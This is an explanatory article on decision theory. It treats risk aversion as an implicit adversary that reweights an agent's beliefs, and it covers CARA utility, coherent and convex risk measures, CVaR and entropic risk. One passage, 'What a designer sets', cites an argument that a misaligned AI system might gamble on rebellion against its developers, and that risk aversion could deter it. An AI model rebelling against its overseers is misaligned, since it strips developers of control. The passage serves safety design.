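# Risk aversion as an implicit adversary reweighting an agent's own beliefs

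## What does it mean to say that a risk-averse agent has an implicit adversary?

Risk aversion is a willingness to give up some average payoff in return for more certainty. For example, a risk-averse agent might choose a guaranteed $40 over a fair coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The toss pays $50 on average, so the agent gives up $10 of average payoff. The example comes from *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal by the research organisation Forethought for training AI systems to be cautious with money and other resources.

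Two descriptions fit this choice, and we can't tell from the choice alone which is right. The usual one is that the agent agrees the coin is fair but dislikes the spread between $100 and nothing. The other is that the agent doesn't mind the spread and simply maximises its average payoff, but treats the coin as likely to land badly. If such an agent gives heads a probability q, the coin is worth 100q dollars to it on average, so it will take the $40 whenever q is below 0.4, that is, whenever it treats tails as more than 60% likely.

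Decision theorists often present the second description as a story about an opponent. For each action the agent considers, an imagined adversary shifts the probabilities to make that action look as bad as possible, and the agent picks the action that still looks best. The shifts must be limited, because otherwise the adversary could make every gamble look hopeless. They also depend on the action: if the $100 were on tails, the adversary would load the coin towards heads. The adversary is implicit because the agent chooses as if playing against one, though it need not have any opponent in mind and may know perfectly well that the coin is fair. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) describes such an agent as "implicitly assuming" a game against an "imaginary adversary". A theorem guarantees that this kind of description exists not only for the coin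 example but for a large class of ways to measure risk.

### States, actions and beliefs

States are the ways the world might turn out, actions are the things the agent can do, and payoffs are what the agent gets from an action in a given state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a cook deciding whether to crack one more egg into an omelette. The two states are that the egg is fresh and that it is rotten. Cracking it gives a large omelette if it is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten, while leaving it out gives a small omelette either way. In the coin example, the states are heads and tails, and taking the $40 is the action that pays the same in both.

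A belief assigns a probability to each state. The reference belief P is the one the agent would state before applying any caution. For a fair coin, P gives each side a probability of one half. The expected value of an action is its average payoff, weighted by the probability of each state, so under P the coin has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50.

In 1926, Frank Ramsey proposed measuring an agent's beliefs by offering a bet and finding the lowest odds the agent will accept, as Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) recount in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*. Ramsey recognized that this measurement goes wrong if extra money matters less to the bettor as the sums grow, or if the bettor is eager or reluctant to gamble. An agent that will pay no more than $38 for the coin toss may think that heads has a 38% chance, or it may think the coin is fair but dislike gambling.

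### Utility and the certainty equivalent

The standard way to represent risk aversion is to leave the agent's probabilities unchanged and replace each payoff with its utility, a number for how much the payoff is worth to the agent. The agent then maximises expected utility instead of expected dollars. If the second $50 adds less utility than the first, the agent will turn down some gambles that would make money on average.

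Forethought recommends a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), u(x) = −exp(−λx), where x is money and λ sets how fast additional money loses its value. (Forethought's version adds 1, which doesn't affect any choice.) "Constant" means that the agent is just as wary of a given gamble when it is rich as when it is poor. Forethought uses a running value of 0.01 per dollar for λ, which gives the $40 a utility of −0.670. The coin's two payoffs have utilities of −0.368 and −1, which average −0.684, so the agent narrowly prefers the sure $40.

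The certainty equivalent, which converts such figures back into dollars, is the sure payoff that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. For this agent and this coin, it is $37.99. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) uses certainty equivalents to measure language models' risk attitudes. In one task, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount, which the experimenters vary from 5 to 15 tokens. The sure amount at which the model switches is its certainty equivalent. A risk-neutral model switches at 10 tokens, and a risk-averse model switches at a lower amount.

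A certainty equivalent measures how cautious an agent is but doesn't explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup than a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Under expected utility theory, both drinkers must have the same concave utility curve, although only one of them gets less from a second cup. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same limit, since someone who takes a small sure sum may want certainty or may have no use for a large sum. An implicit adversary is a third possible explanation for the same choice.

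### Reweighting and its limits

Reweighting means replacing the reference belief P with another distribution Q. Suppose Q gives tails 62% and heads 38%. The adversary has then multiplied the chance of tails, the bad outcome, by a ratio Q/P of 1.24. Since probabilities sum to one, it must take the extra weight from heads, where the ratio is 0.76. The expected value of the coin under Q is $38, almost exactly the certainty equivalent from the CARA curve.

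One way to limit the adversary is to fix in advance the set of distributions it may choose from, called the ambiguity set. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) defines it as a family of distributions consistent with prior knowledge about the uncertainty. The decision maker then looks for the action whose worst expected result over the set is best.

Suppose the ambiguity set for the coin contains every chance of heads from 40% to 60%. The adversary picks 40%, which makes the toss worth $40, so the agent is indifferent between the toss and the money. If the set extends below 40%, the agent takes the money. Rahimian and Mehrotra point out what happens at the extremes. If the set contains only the true distribution, the adversary has no choice to make, and the agent uses ordinary expected value. If the set contains every possible distribution, it includes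 a coin that always lands tails, so the agent would rather have one cent than the toss.

The other way to limit the adversary is to impose a penalty. The adversary may choose any distribution, but the penalty grows as that distribution moves further from P, and it is added to the agent's expected payoff. The adversary stops where moving further would add more to the penalty than it would take from the expected payoff. It can therefore raise the probability of tails well above 62% while the coin keeps its value of $38, because that value includes the penalty.

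Here are four ways to value the same coin toss against the same $40.

| How the agent values the coin | Value | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, heads at 50% | $50 | coin |
| CARA utility with λ = 0.01, heads at 50% | $37.99 | $40 |
| Expected value, heads at 38% | $38 | $40 |
| Lowest expected value, heads anywhere from 38% to 62% | $38 | $40 |

### Known and unknown odds

So far the agent has known the odds. Economists use the word "risk" only for that situation and call it "ambiguity" when the odds are unknown. Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921, though he called the second case "uncertainty". Gilboa and Marinacci give the example of John, a 70-year-old smoker who is considering extra insurance against heart disease. In May 2010, five online calculators given the same medical details estimated his chance of developing it within ten years, with results ranging from 25% to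 53%. John could average the five estimates, but he doesn't know how much weight each calculator deserves.

Ambiguity affects choices even when the best single estimate is clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who can bet on several tennis matches. She knows the players in one match are very evenly matched and knows nothing about the players in another. She should presumably put each player's chance at one half in both matches, but it still seems reasonable to bet only on the first. Experiments since Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 work have found that many people prefer known odds.

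An ambiguity set naturally represents ignorance like John's, and his would contain every probability from 25% to 53%. The name can mislead, because the same mathematical object also describes an agent who knows that a coin is fair. The set may then reflect only how much the agent dislikes a gamble.

### Three grounds for caution

Someone who wants to build a cautious agent, or to defend one, can appeal to at least three different grounds.

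A fixed pessimist maximizes expected value under one belief, which leans towards bad outcomes before the agent considers any action. A fixed pessimist who takes the $40 treats this coin as loaded towards tails, and still does so if someone moves the $100 to tails.

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known odds over otherwise similar bets with unknown odds. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed its best-known formal version, maxmin expected utility, which ranks each action by its lowest expected utility over a set of beliefs.

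Robust Bayesian decision theory starts from a stated belief and considers a class of alternatives around it, because nobody can write down exactly the right probabilities or model. The analyst either checks whether the decision stays the same across the class or looks for the decision that performs best across it.

The running example shows how these grounds differ. An agent that is averse only to ambiguity, and values each dollar equally, will take the toss if it knows the coin is fair, but may well prefer the $40 if the coin is bent and nobody has ever thrown it. A robust Bayesian would ask how wrong the figure of 50% could be, since the decision changes only if the true chance of heads is below 40%. An error that large is implausible for a coin with a long record of fair tosses but plausible for the bent one. The fixed pessimist takes the $40 in both cases if its belief leans far enough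 towards tails.

The formulas are less helpful for distinguishing the grounds. Hill (2018) notes in *Decision under Uncertainty* that the worst-case rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler also appears in robust statistics, under the name Γ-maximin. An engineer who finds "maximise the minimum over a set" in an agent's code knows how the agent computes its choice, but not why the set contains what it does. The set can also represent more than one kind of doubt. Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, separate doubt about how much weight each candidate model deserves from doubt about the models themselves. With the bent coin, the first is doubt about its bias, and the second is doubt that its tosses have a steady bias at all.

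### What a designer sets

People usually acquire their attitude to risk without anyone choosing it, but some developers are trying to choose it for artificial agents. Forethought argues that a misaligned AI system, one with goals its developers did not intend, would be less inclined to gamble on rebellion if it were risk-averse, because it would find a modest, reliable payment for cooperating more attractive. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) pursue the same aim in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, and note that developers can feasibly train for it only on low-stakes gambles. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) covers experiments with writing risk aversion into a model's constitution, the document that describes the character its developers want, and contains a warning against relying on such training for safety before anyone understands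 its side effects. Mikaelson and colleagues give an everyday reason to care, observing that an agent can serve its user badly by being too cautious as well as by being too bold.

An agent's risk parameter fixes how it weighs possible worlds, though the designer who sets it is likely to think of it only as a taste. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) show this in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* for a decision maker who has one working model of the world and fears that it is slightly wrong. They describe the same cautious behaviour as a stronger aversion to risk, as expectations slanted away from the working model, and as the work of a "malevolent second agent". A single number, θ, sets the penalty on this second agent for distorting the model, and control engineers call −1/θ the risk-sensitivity parameter. Lowering θ therefore makes the agent more averse to risk and also reduces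 its adversary's penalty for distortion.

The effect depends heavily on the stakes. Forethought also considers a much less risk-averse agent, with λ = 0.000001. This agent values the $100 coin at a tiny fraction of a cent...

less than its average of $50, so anyone who tested it on that gamble would call it risk-neutral. Raise the prize to $1 million and the same agent values the toss at about $380,000, the price that an expected-value maximiser would put on it if heads had a 38% chance. With λ at 0.01, the million-dollar toss is worth about $69, which corresponds to a chance of heads of roughly 7 in 100,000. No designer has to write either of those probabilities down for the agent to act on them.

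The agent's choices alone do not show whether it also reports the reweighted probabilities as its beliefs. Suppose an AI agent buys parts for a factory and pays extra for a supplier that never fails. A manager who asks it how likely the cheaper supplier is to fail needs the reference belief, meaning the probability before reweighting. If the answer already includes the agent's caution and the manager then adds a safety margin, the factory pays for the same caution twice.

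## Why is every coherent risk measure a worst case over a set of beliefs?

The theorem behind the implicit adversary comes from finance. A bank has to hold enough capital to absorb its losses, so its regulator needs a rule that turns an uncertain payoff into a single number. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that such a rule should have, and called a rule coherent if it has all four. Every coherent rule gives each payoff its lowest expected value over some fixed set of beliefs, even though none of the four properties involves an adversary or a probability.

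### The four axioms

Let X and Y be gambles, each of them a list of payoffs with one entry per state. In terms of V, the value of a gamble to the agent, the axioms are:

- Monotonicity: if X pays at least as much as Y in every state, then V(X) ≥ V(Y).
- Sure money: V(X + m) = V(X) + m for every sure amount m.
- Scaling: V(kX) = kV(X) for every number k ≥ 0.
- Pooling: V(X + Y) ≥ V(X) + V(Y).

Monotonicity is the hardest to dispute. An agent that violates it will sometimes pay to get rid of a free lottery ticket.

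Under the sure-money axiom, a guaranteed $10 adds exactly $10 to the value of any gamble. If the agent values the $100 coin toss at $38, it must value a toss that pays $110 or $10 at $48. This is useful to regulators because, if V(X) is −$95, they know that $95 of extra cash brings the position's value up to zero. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) obeys the axiom, but many ordinary risk-averse agents don't. For example, an agent whose utility is the square root of its money values the $100 toss at $25. If we add a sure $100 to both outcomes, the value rises to about $145.71 instead of $125. The agent minds the same gamble less when it is richer, so it violates the axiom and the theorem doesn't cover it.

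Scaling means that a prize ten times as large makes the toss worth ten times as much. The CARA agent does not satisfy this property because it becomes more cautious as the stakes rise.

Pooling is the axiom about diversification. Holding two gambles should be worth at least the sum of their separate values, because losses on one may coincide with gains on the other. For example, a cautious agent might value a bet that pays $100 on heads at $38, and a bet that pays $100 on tails at $38, but holding both on the same toss guarantees $100. Fröhlich and Williamson (2022), in *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, observe that much depends on this axiom.

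### The proof for finitely many states

Suppose there are n states, and write a gamble as X = (x₁, …, xₙ). For any list of weights q = (q₁, …, qₙ), let q·X = q₁x₁ + … + qₙxₙ. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, they form a probability distribution Q, and q·X is the expected value E_Q[X].

The theorem states that V satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a non-empty, closed set S of distributions such that, for every gamble X,

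V(X) = min over Q in S of E_Q[X].

To find the set, start from V and collect every distribution that never puts a gamble's expected value below the agent's own valuation:

S = {Q : E_Q[X] ≥ V(X) for every gamble X}.

By construction, an adversary choosing from S can't lower the expected value of any gamble X below V(X). We still have to show that it can always reach V(X).

Scaling and pooling together make V concave. For any t between 0 and 1,

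V(tX + (1−t)Y) ≥ V(tX) + V((1−t)Y) = tV(X) + (1−t)V(Y).

The graph of a concave function is shaped like a dome or a roof, and at any point we can rest a flat sheet on top of it. The sheet touches the graph at that point and nowhere passes below it. Mathematicians call it a supporting hyperplane. Pick a gamble X₀ and let q₁, …, qₙ be the slopes of the sheet there, one for each state. Then for every gamble X,

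V(X) ≤ V(X₀) + q·(X − X₀).  (1)

These slopes are the adversary's probabilities. To see why, we substitute particular gambles into (1).

Let X be X₀ with one extra dollar in state i. Monotonicity gives V(X) ≥ V(X₀), while the right-hand side of (1) is V(X₀) + qᵢ. So qᵢ can't be negative.

Let X be X₀ with one extra dollar in every state. The left-hand side is then V(X₀) + 1 by the sure-money axiom, so the slopes sum to at least one. Taking a dollar away in every state likewise shows that they sum to at most one. The slopes therefore form a probability distribution, which we call Q₀.

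Finally, let X be 2X₀ in (1). By scaling, the left-hand side is 2V(X₀), which gives V(X₀) ≤ E_Q₀[X₀]. Setting X to zero gives the opposite inequality, because scaling also makes V(0) = 0. Hence E_Q₀[X₀] = V(X₀). The two X₀ terms in (1) now cancel and leave V(X) ≤ E_Q₀[X] for every X, so Q₀ belongs to S and gives X₀ an expected value of exactly V(X₀). Since X₀ could be any gamble, this completes the proof.

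For the agent whose set contains every chance of heads from 38% to 62%, V is the lower of 0.38h + 0.62t and 0.62h + 0.38t, where h is the payoff on heads and t is the payoff on tails. The graph of V is a roof with two flat sides that meet in a ridge where h = t. On the side where heads pays more, an extra dollar on heads adds 38 cents to V and an extra dollar on tails adds 62 cents, so the slopes are the adversary's probabilities. On the ridge, the payoff is certain and changing the odds doesn't affect its value, so many sheets rest there, one for each chance of heads in the set.

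The converse is easier to prove. Let V be the lowest expected value over any closed, non-empty set of distributions. A better payoff in some state can't lower any of the expected values, a sure amount m adds m to all of them, and multiplying the stakes by k multiplies all of them by k. Pooling holds because the adversary must choose one distribution for the pair, but could choose a different one for each gamble held alone. For example, it can't load the coin against the bets on heads and on tails at the same time.

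### How far the agent's values determine the set

Different sets can produce the same V. An adversary that can choose only 38% or 62% for heads does as much damage as one that can choose any probability from 38% to 62%, because a mixture of two distributions never gives a lower expected value than the worse of the two. We can therefore add all the mixtures to a set without changing V.

If we require the set to be closed and convex, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its members, only one set is left. Martin (2022), in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, states as part of the theorem that we can recover a set of distributions from its extreme expected values exactly when the set is closed and convex. This again follows from a separating hyperplane. If a distribution lies outside a closed convex set, some gamble has a lower expected value under it than under any member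 of the set, so the definition of S excludes it.

Large sets can be awkward to compute with. When the set has flat sides, the adversary only has to consider its corners, but there may be very many. Sopasakis, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2019), in *Risk-averse risk-constrained optimal control*, count 252 corners for one common risk measure (CVaR) with ten equally likely states, and 51,480 with fifteen. They describe the set by its inequalities instead of listing its corners.

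The axioms don't require the set S to contain the reference belief P. The definition of S implies that P is in S exactly when the agent never values a gamble above its average under P. An agent whose set contains only the belief that heads has a 38% chance obeys all four axioms. But it would pay up to $62 for a bet that pays $100 on tails, so it is not risk-averse in the usual sense.

Even when P is in the set, the agent may be indifferent to some risks. Ang, Sun and Yao (2015), in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*, give an example with three states that are equally likely under P. The adversary can only raise the probability of the middle state, to at most a half, and must take equally from the other two. A gamble that pays −$1, nothing and $1 in the three states averages zero whatever the adversary does, so the agent charges nothing for bearing that risk. Ang and colleagues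 prove that, with finitely many states, a coherent agent values every uncertain gamble below its average exactly when P is in the interior of the set, meaning that the adversary can move at least a little in every direction.

A designer can also combine two coherent rules by always taking the lower of their values. The result is coherent, and its adversary can choose any belief from either rule's set or any mixture of them. Taking the higher value doesn't always give a coherent rule. Suppose one rule puts heads at 38% and the other at 62%. The combined rule would then value a $100 bet on heads and a $100 bet on tails at $62 each. Pooling fails because the two bets together pay only $100, less than the $124 total of their separate values.

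With infinitely many states, the theorem needs one more assumption. *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints* (Föllmer and Schied, 2002) shows that for bounded payoffs it is enough that, whenever the payoffs of a sequence of gambles decrease towards a limit, the values V assigns to those gambles converge to the value it assigns to the limit. The adversary may then approach the lowest value without reaching it.

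### Dropping the scaling axiom

Scaling is the axiom that people most often give up. Föllmer and Schied's reason is that a very large position may be hard to sell, so that risk grows faster than size. An agent that drops scaling has to weaken pooling too. If two copies of the same gamble must be worth at least twice as much as one, the agent can't become more cautious as the stakes rise. Föllmer and Schied therefore replace both axioms with a rule about diversification:

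V(tX + (1−t)Y) ≥ tV(X) + (1−t)V(Y) for t between 0 and 1.

When an agent splits its money between two gambles, the mix is worth at least the weighted average of their values. The proof derived this property, concavity, from scaling and pooling. Because V is concave, the risk measure −V is convex, which is why the wider class is called convex risk measures.

Most of the proof survives. A supporting hyperplane still exists at every gamble X₀, and its slopes still form a probability distribution Q₀, because the steps that used monotonicity and sure money didn't involve scaling. Only the last step fails. What remains is (1), which we can rearrange as

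V(X) − E_Q₀[X] ≤ V(X₀) − E_Q₀[X₀] for every X.

In the coherent case the right-hand side was zero, but now it may be positive, and it becomes the adversary's penalty. For any distribution Q, define

c(Q) = the largest value, over all gambles X, of V(X) − E_Q[X],

and let c(Q) be infinite if there is no largest value because the difference grows without limit. It follows at once that V(X) ≤ E_Q[X] + c(Q) for every X and Q. At X₀ the two sides are equal when Q is Q₀. Therefore

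V(X) = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + c(Q) }.

The agent accepts a gamble X if V(X) ≥ 0. Föllmer and Schied show that the penalty c(Q) is the largest expected loss under Q among the gambles the agent accepts. The adversary therefore incurs a large penalty for choosing a distribution under which some accepted gambles would go very badly. They also show that this is the smallest penalty that reproduces V, although larger ones sometimes work too.

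Coherent measures are the special case in which the penalty is always zero or infinite. If some gamble X has V(X) above E_Q[X], scaling up the gamble makes the difference arbitrarily large, so c(Q) is infinite. Otherwise c(Q) is zero, and Q belongs to S.

Suppose a fair coin pays a prize on heads and nothing on tails. If the adversary sets the chance of heads to q, the penalty is 200(q − 0.5)² dollars. The table gives the adversary's best choice of q.

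| Prize | Chance of heads the adversary picks | Expected payoff | Penalty | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 47.5% | $4.75 | $0.13 | $4.88 |
| $100 | 25% | $25 | $12.50 | $37.50 |
| $1,000 | 0% | $0 | $50 | $50 |

The CARA agent is nearly risk-neutral about $10 but treats the $1,000 prize as impossible to win. A coherent agent can't do this, because its adversary picks the same odds at every scale. The CARA agent also belongs to the convex class, with a penalty based on relative entropy, which measures how far one distribution is from another.

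### Measures that no adversary can reproduce

Value at risk, a widely used measure, falls outside both classes. At the 5% level, it values a gamble at the highest amount the payoff has at most a 5% chance of falling below. Suppose a borrower has a 4% chance of defaulting on a loan, and the lender earns $5 if the borrower repays and loses $100 otherwise. The payoff falls below $5 only 4% of the time, so this rule values the loan at $5.

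Suppose the lender makes two such loans to independent borrowers. The chance of at least one default is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, and a single default leaves the lender with a net loss of $95. The pair is therefore worth −$95, though the two loans valued separately add up to $10. A single loan of twice the size is still worth $10, so a lender following the rule would rather lend all its money to one borrower than split it between two.

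Value at risk satisfies the other three axioms, but it doesn't depend on the size of the losses in the worst 5% of cases. The single loan would be worth $5 even if a default cost $1 million. Value at risk also violates the weaker rule about diversification, because half of each loan is worth −$47.50, less than the $5 for a single loan. Every ambiguity set and every penalty produces a V that satisfies that rule, so no adversary of either kind can reproduce value at risk.

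Mean minus variance fails for a different reason. It goes back to Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on investment, and it takes the average payoff and subtracts a multiple of the variance. With a multiple of 0.005, the $100 toss is worth 50 − 0.005 × 2,500 = $37.50, and the $10 toss is worth $4.88. Both figures match the table. But the $1,000 toss is worth 500 − 0.005 × 250,000 = −$750. The agent would pay up to $750 to avoid a free chance of winning $1,000, which violates monotonicity.

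Without the monotonicity axiom, the weights can go negative. Under mean minus variance, the supporting hyperplane at the $1,000 toss has a slope of −2 for heads and 3 for tails. These slopes sum to one because the criterion satisfies the sure-money axiom, but they aren't probabilities. For bets on this coin, mean minus variance uses the same penalty as the agent in the table, except that the table's adversary can't lower the chance of heads below zero. The two agents therefore value prizes differently only above $200.

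Measuring the spread in dollars instead of squared dollars is a partial fix. Ang and colleagues analyse a rule that subtracts from the average payoff λ times the root mean square of shortfalls below that average, counting outcomes above it as zero. This rule is coherent for any λ from 0 to 1. Above 1, monotonicity fails again. With λ = 1.1, the rule values a free 10% chance of winning $100 at about −$0.44.

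### Earlier forms in statistics and the theory of betting

Versions of the theorem are older than coherent risk measures. Ang and colleagues point to Peter Huber's 1981 book on robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when the data don't quite fit the assumed model. Researchers in that field often worry that a small share ε of the observations comes from an unknown source. The set then contains every mixture that gives weight 1 − ε to P and weight ε to any distribution, so the worst-case value of a gamble is (1 − ε) times its average under P plus ε times its lowest payoff. For the fair coin and ε = 24%, this gives the familiar range of 38% to 62% for heads.

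Peter Walley reached the same mathematics by thinking about bets. In his 1991 theory, an agent's lower prevision for a gamble is the highest price the agent would pay for it. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* lists only three axioms: scaling, pooling, and a rule that a gamble is worth at least its lowest payoff. The other two of Artzner's axioms follow from these. For monotonicity, suppose X pays at least as much as Y in every state. Then X is Y plus a gamble that never loses, so by pooling X must be worth at least as much as Y.

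In Miranda's example, Jack is a game-show finalist about to draw a ball from an urn. Prize A pays €10,000 for green, €5,000 for red and nothing for black. Prize B pays nothing for green, €5,000 for red and €9,000 for black. If Jack will pay €5,000 for A and €5,500 for B, he could spend €10,500 to win at most €10,000. No distribution over the three colours justifies both prices, so his set of beliefs is empty. If he offers only €4,000 for B, the set is no longer empty. Lecture slides from North Carolina State University (2022) show that it contains every distribution under which A averages at least €5,000 and B at least €4,000. The worst of these for someone holding both prizes is half green and half black, which gives an average of €9,500. Jack should therefore be willing to pay €500 more for the pair than the sum of his separate prices.

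Fröhlich and Williamson credit Pelessoni and Vicig (2003) with observing that, for bounded payoffs, coherent risk measures and Walley's coherent prices are the same objects. Jack's set of beliefs reflects real ignorance about the urn. When the odds are known, Fröhlich and Williamson call such a set "hallucinated ambiguity".

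## How far does each common risk measure distort the agent's probabilities?

The theorem guarantees that a cautious agent with a coherent or convex risk measure has an adversary, but the adversary's strength depends on the measure. Most common risk measures restrict the ratio Q/P, in different ways. To compare them, we can set each one so that it values the $100 coin toss at about $38.

### Conditional value at risk

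CVaR at level α is the average payoff over the worst share α of outcomes. At α = 0.8, we discard the best 20% of outcomes. For the coin, this leaves 50 percentage points of tails and 30 of heads, so the average is 30/80 of $100, or $37.50.

The adversary behind this number can multiply any probability by at most 1/α. Sopasakis and colleagues write the ambiguity set as every distribution with 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α. To do the most damage, the adversary multiplies the probability of the worst outcome by 1/α, then the next worst, and so on until no probability is left for the better outcomes. With α = 0.8 the cap is 1.25, so tails rises from 50% to 62.5% and heads gets the remaining 37.5%.

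A second formula gives the same value without any sorting, which makes it convenient for computers:

V(X) = max over t of { t − (1/α) E_P[max(t − X, 0)] }.

For the coin the best choice is t = 100, which gives 100 − 1.25 × 50 = 37.5.

If α is 0.5 or less, the adversary can raise the probability of tails to 100%, so the toss is worth nothing to the agent, however large the prize.

*Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) describes this adversary as one that conditions P on an event of its choice with probability at least α under P. (A single coin has no event with a probability of exactly 80%, so we have to imagine splitting heads into smaller events.) At α = 0.05, the adversary can rule out outcomes with a total probability of 95% under P. Breuer and Csiszár object that errors in estimating P from data could not plausibly produce such distributions. A small α can therefore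 represent a strong dislike of bad outcomes, but hardly doubt about a statistical model.

### Entropic risk

The entropic risk measure is minus the certainty equivalent of an agent with CARA utility:

V(X) = −(1/λ) ln E_P[exp(−λX)].

The entropic risk measure sets no cap on how far its adversary can shift the agent's probabilities P, but it penalizes the shifted probabilities Q by D(Q‖P)/λ, where D(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) is the relative entropy and λ is the agent's risk aversion. At λ = 0.01 per dollar, each unit of relative entropy adds $100 to the penalty.

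We can find the adversary's best move with a little algebra. Let Z = E_P[exp(−λX)], and define a distribution Q* by

qᵢ* = pᵢ exp(−λxᵢ) / Z.

If we write out the relative entropy of any distribution Q from Q*, the logarithm splits into three parts:

D(Q‖Q*) = D(Q‖P) + λE_Q[X] + ln Z.

Dividing by λ and rearranging gives

E_Q[X] + (1/λ) D(Q‖P) = −(1/λ) ln Z + (1/λ) D(Q‖Q*).

The adversary minimises the left-hand side, which is the expected payoff plus the penalty. On the right, Q appears only in the last term, which is zero when Q = Q* and positive otherwise. So the adversary picks Q*, and the minimum is −(1/λ) ln Z, the CARA certainty equivalent. This is the variational formula for relative entropy. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit it to Donsker and Varadhan in a later survey, also called *Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

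For the coin, exp(−λx) is 1 for tails and 0.368 for heads, so the adversary gives tails a probability of 1/1.368, or 73.1%. The expected payoff falls to $26.89 and the penalty adds $11.09, for a total of $37.99 (the difference is due to rounding). This adversary distorts the odds much more than CVaR's does, though the two agents would pay almost the same for the toss.

Under the exponential form with λ = 0.01, an outcome's odds relative to another double for every $69 less that it pays. Actuaries call this reweighting the Esscher transform. Breuer and Csiszár note a close analogy with statistical mechanics, where higher-energy states have exponentially smaller probabilities. Payoff corresponds to energy and λ to inverse temperature, so a more risk-averse agent puts more probability on the lowest payoffs, as a colder system has more probability in its lowest-energy states.

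If P is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the tilt shifts the bell curve down by λσ² without changing its shape. A normally distributed payoff with a mean and standard deviation of $50 has a mean of $25 under Q. The penalty adds back half of that drop, so the agent values the gamble at $37.50.

### Balls around the reference belief

An adversary can also face a fixed limit on relative entropy instead of a penalty, so that it may choose any Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ r. When r = −ln α, the resulting risk measure is the entropic value at risk at level α. Sopasakis and colleagues define it this way, and *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) gives the same limit, although its α is one minus theirs.

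This adversary also tilts P exponentially, as long as its budget is too small to put all the weight on the worst payoff. The difference is that λ is no longer a constant. It takes whatever value uses up the budget on the gamble in question:

V(X) = max over λ > 0 of { −(1/λ) ln E_P[exp(−λX)] − r/λ }.

A radius of 0.029, which corresponds to α = 0.971, raises the probability of tails to 62% and gives the coin a value of $38. At α = 0.8, CVaR gives $37.50 but the entropic value at risk is only about $18, so a designer can't carry a value of α over from one measure to the other.

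The chi-squared ball measures the distance from P by the average squared deviation of the ratio from one:

χ²(Q, P) = E_P[(Q/P − 1)²] ≤ r.

Write μ for the mean of X under P and σ for its standard deviation. The change in the expected payoff is

E_Q[X] − μ = E_P[(Q/P − 1)(X − μ)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this can't be lower than −√r × σ. The adversary reaches that bound by making the ratio fall in a straight line as the payoff rises:

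Q/P = 1 − √r (X − μ)/σ, and so V(X) = μ − √r × σ.

The coin's payoff has a mean and standard deviation of $50. Valuing it at $38 requires √r = 0.24, which multiplies the probability of tails by 1.24 and that of heads by 0.76, so the probability of tails rises from 50% to 62%.

The simple formula works only while the ratio stays at or above zero for every outcome. Otherwise it fails as mean minus variance did. It values a free 1% chance of $100 at −$1.39, although the real adversary can lower the ticket's value only to zero. With a penalty in place of the ball, chi-squared produces the table of coin prizes in the previous section, where 200(q − 0.5)² is 50 times χ².

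### Weighting outcomes by rank

A distortion risk measure reweights outcomes using only their probabilities and their order from worst to best. A function w, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1, gives the worst share s of outcomes a total weight of w(s), so an outcome that occupies the ranks from s to s′ gets the weight w(s′) − w(s). If w is concave, the bad ranks get more weight than P gives them, and the measure is coherent. CVaR uses w(s) = min(s/α, 1). For a fair coin that pays less on tails, w(s) = s^0.69 gives tails a weight of 0.5^0.69, or 62%.

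An agent with w(s) = 1 − (1 − s)² values a gamble at the average of the lower of two independent draws. Two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads a quarter of the time, so a toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails is worth $25 to this agent. The agent's implicit adversary raises the probability of tails from 50% to 75%.

Economists usually say such an agent has rank-dependent preferences, while people in finance speak of spectral risk measures. Fröhlich and Williamson count at least six authors who arrived at this family with different motivations, including Menahem Yaari, who studied choice under risk in 1987, and Lara Buchak, who gave a philosophical defence of risk aversion in 2013. A spectral measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. For example, with ε = 24%, the rule from robust statistics in the previous section puts 76% of the weight on the ordinary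 average (CVaR at level 1) and 24% on the worst payoff (CVaR at level 0).

Shigeo Kusuoka showed in 2001 that CVaRs are the building blocks of a much wider class. Suppose a coherent measure is law-invariant, so that it depends only on the probabilities of payoffs and not on which events produce them. Then there is a set M of recipes for averaging CVaRs such that

V(X) = min over μ in M of the μ-weighted average of CVaR_α(X).

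The relative-entropy and chi-squared balls both satisfy the conditions, so their adversaries choose among mixtures of CVaR adversaries, even though the balls' definitions don't involve ranks. *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations* (2012) notes that different sets M can give the same risk measure.

Kusuoka assumed that P can split any event into smaller ones, which is true of a spinner but not of a single coin. Without this assumption, the theorem can fail. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, and an agent's set contains every chance of heads from 40% to 60%. The agent discounts bets on heads but values bets on tails at their full average. Its risk measure is law-invariant only because no two different bets on this coin have the same distribution of payoffs. No set of CVaR mixtures can match this agent, because every CVaR below level 1 discounts every uncertain gamble. *Risk Forms*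 (2018) recovers the theorem for every P, including single coins, with the stronger assumption that one rule values all gambles under all probability distributions, instead of all gambles under one.

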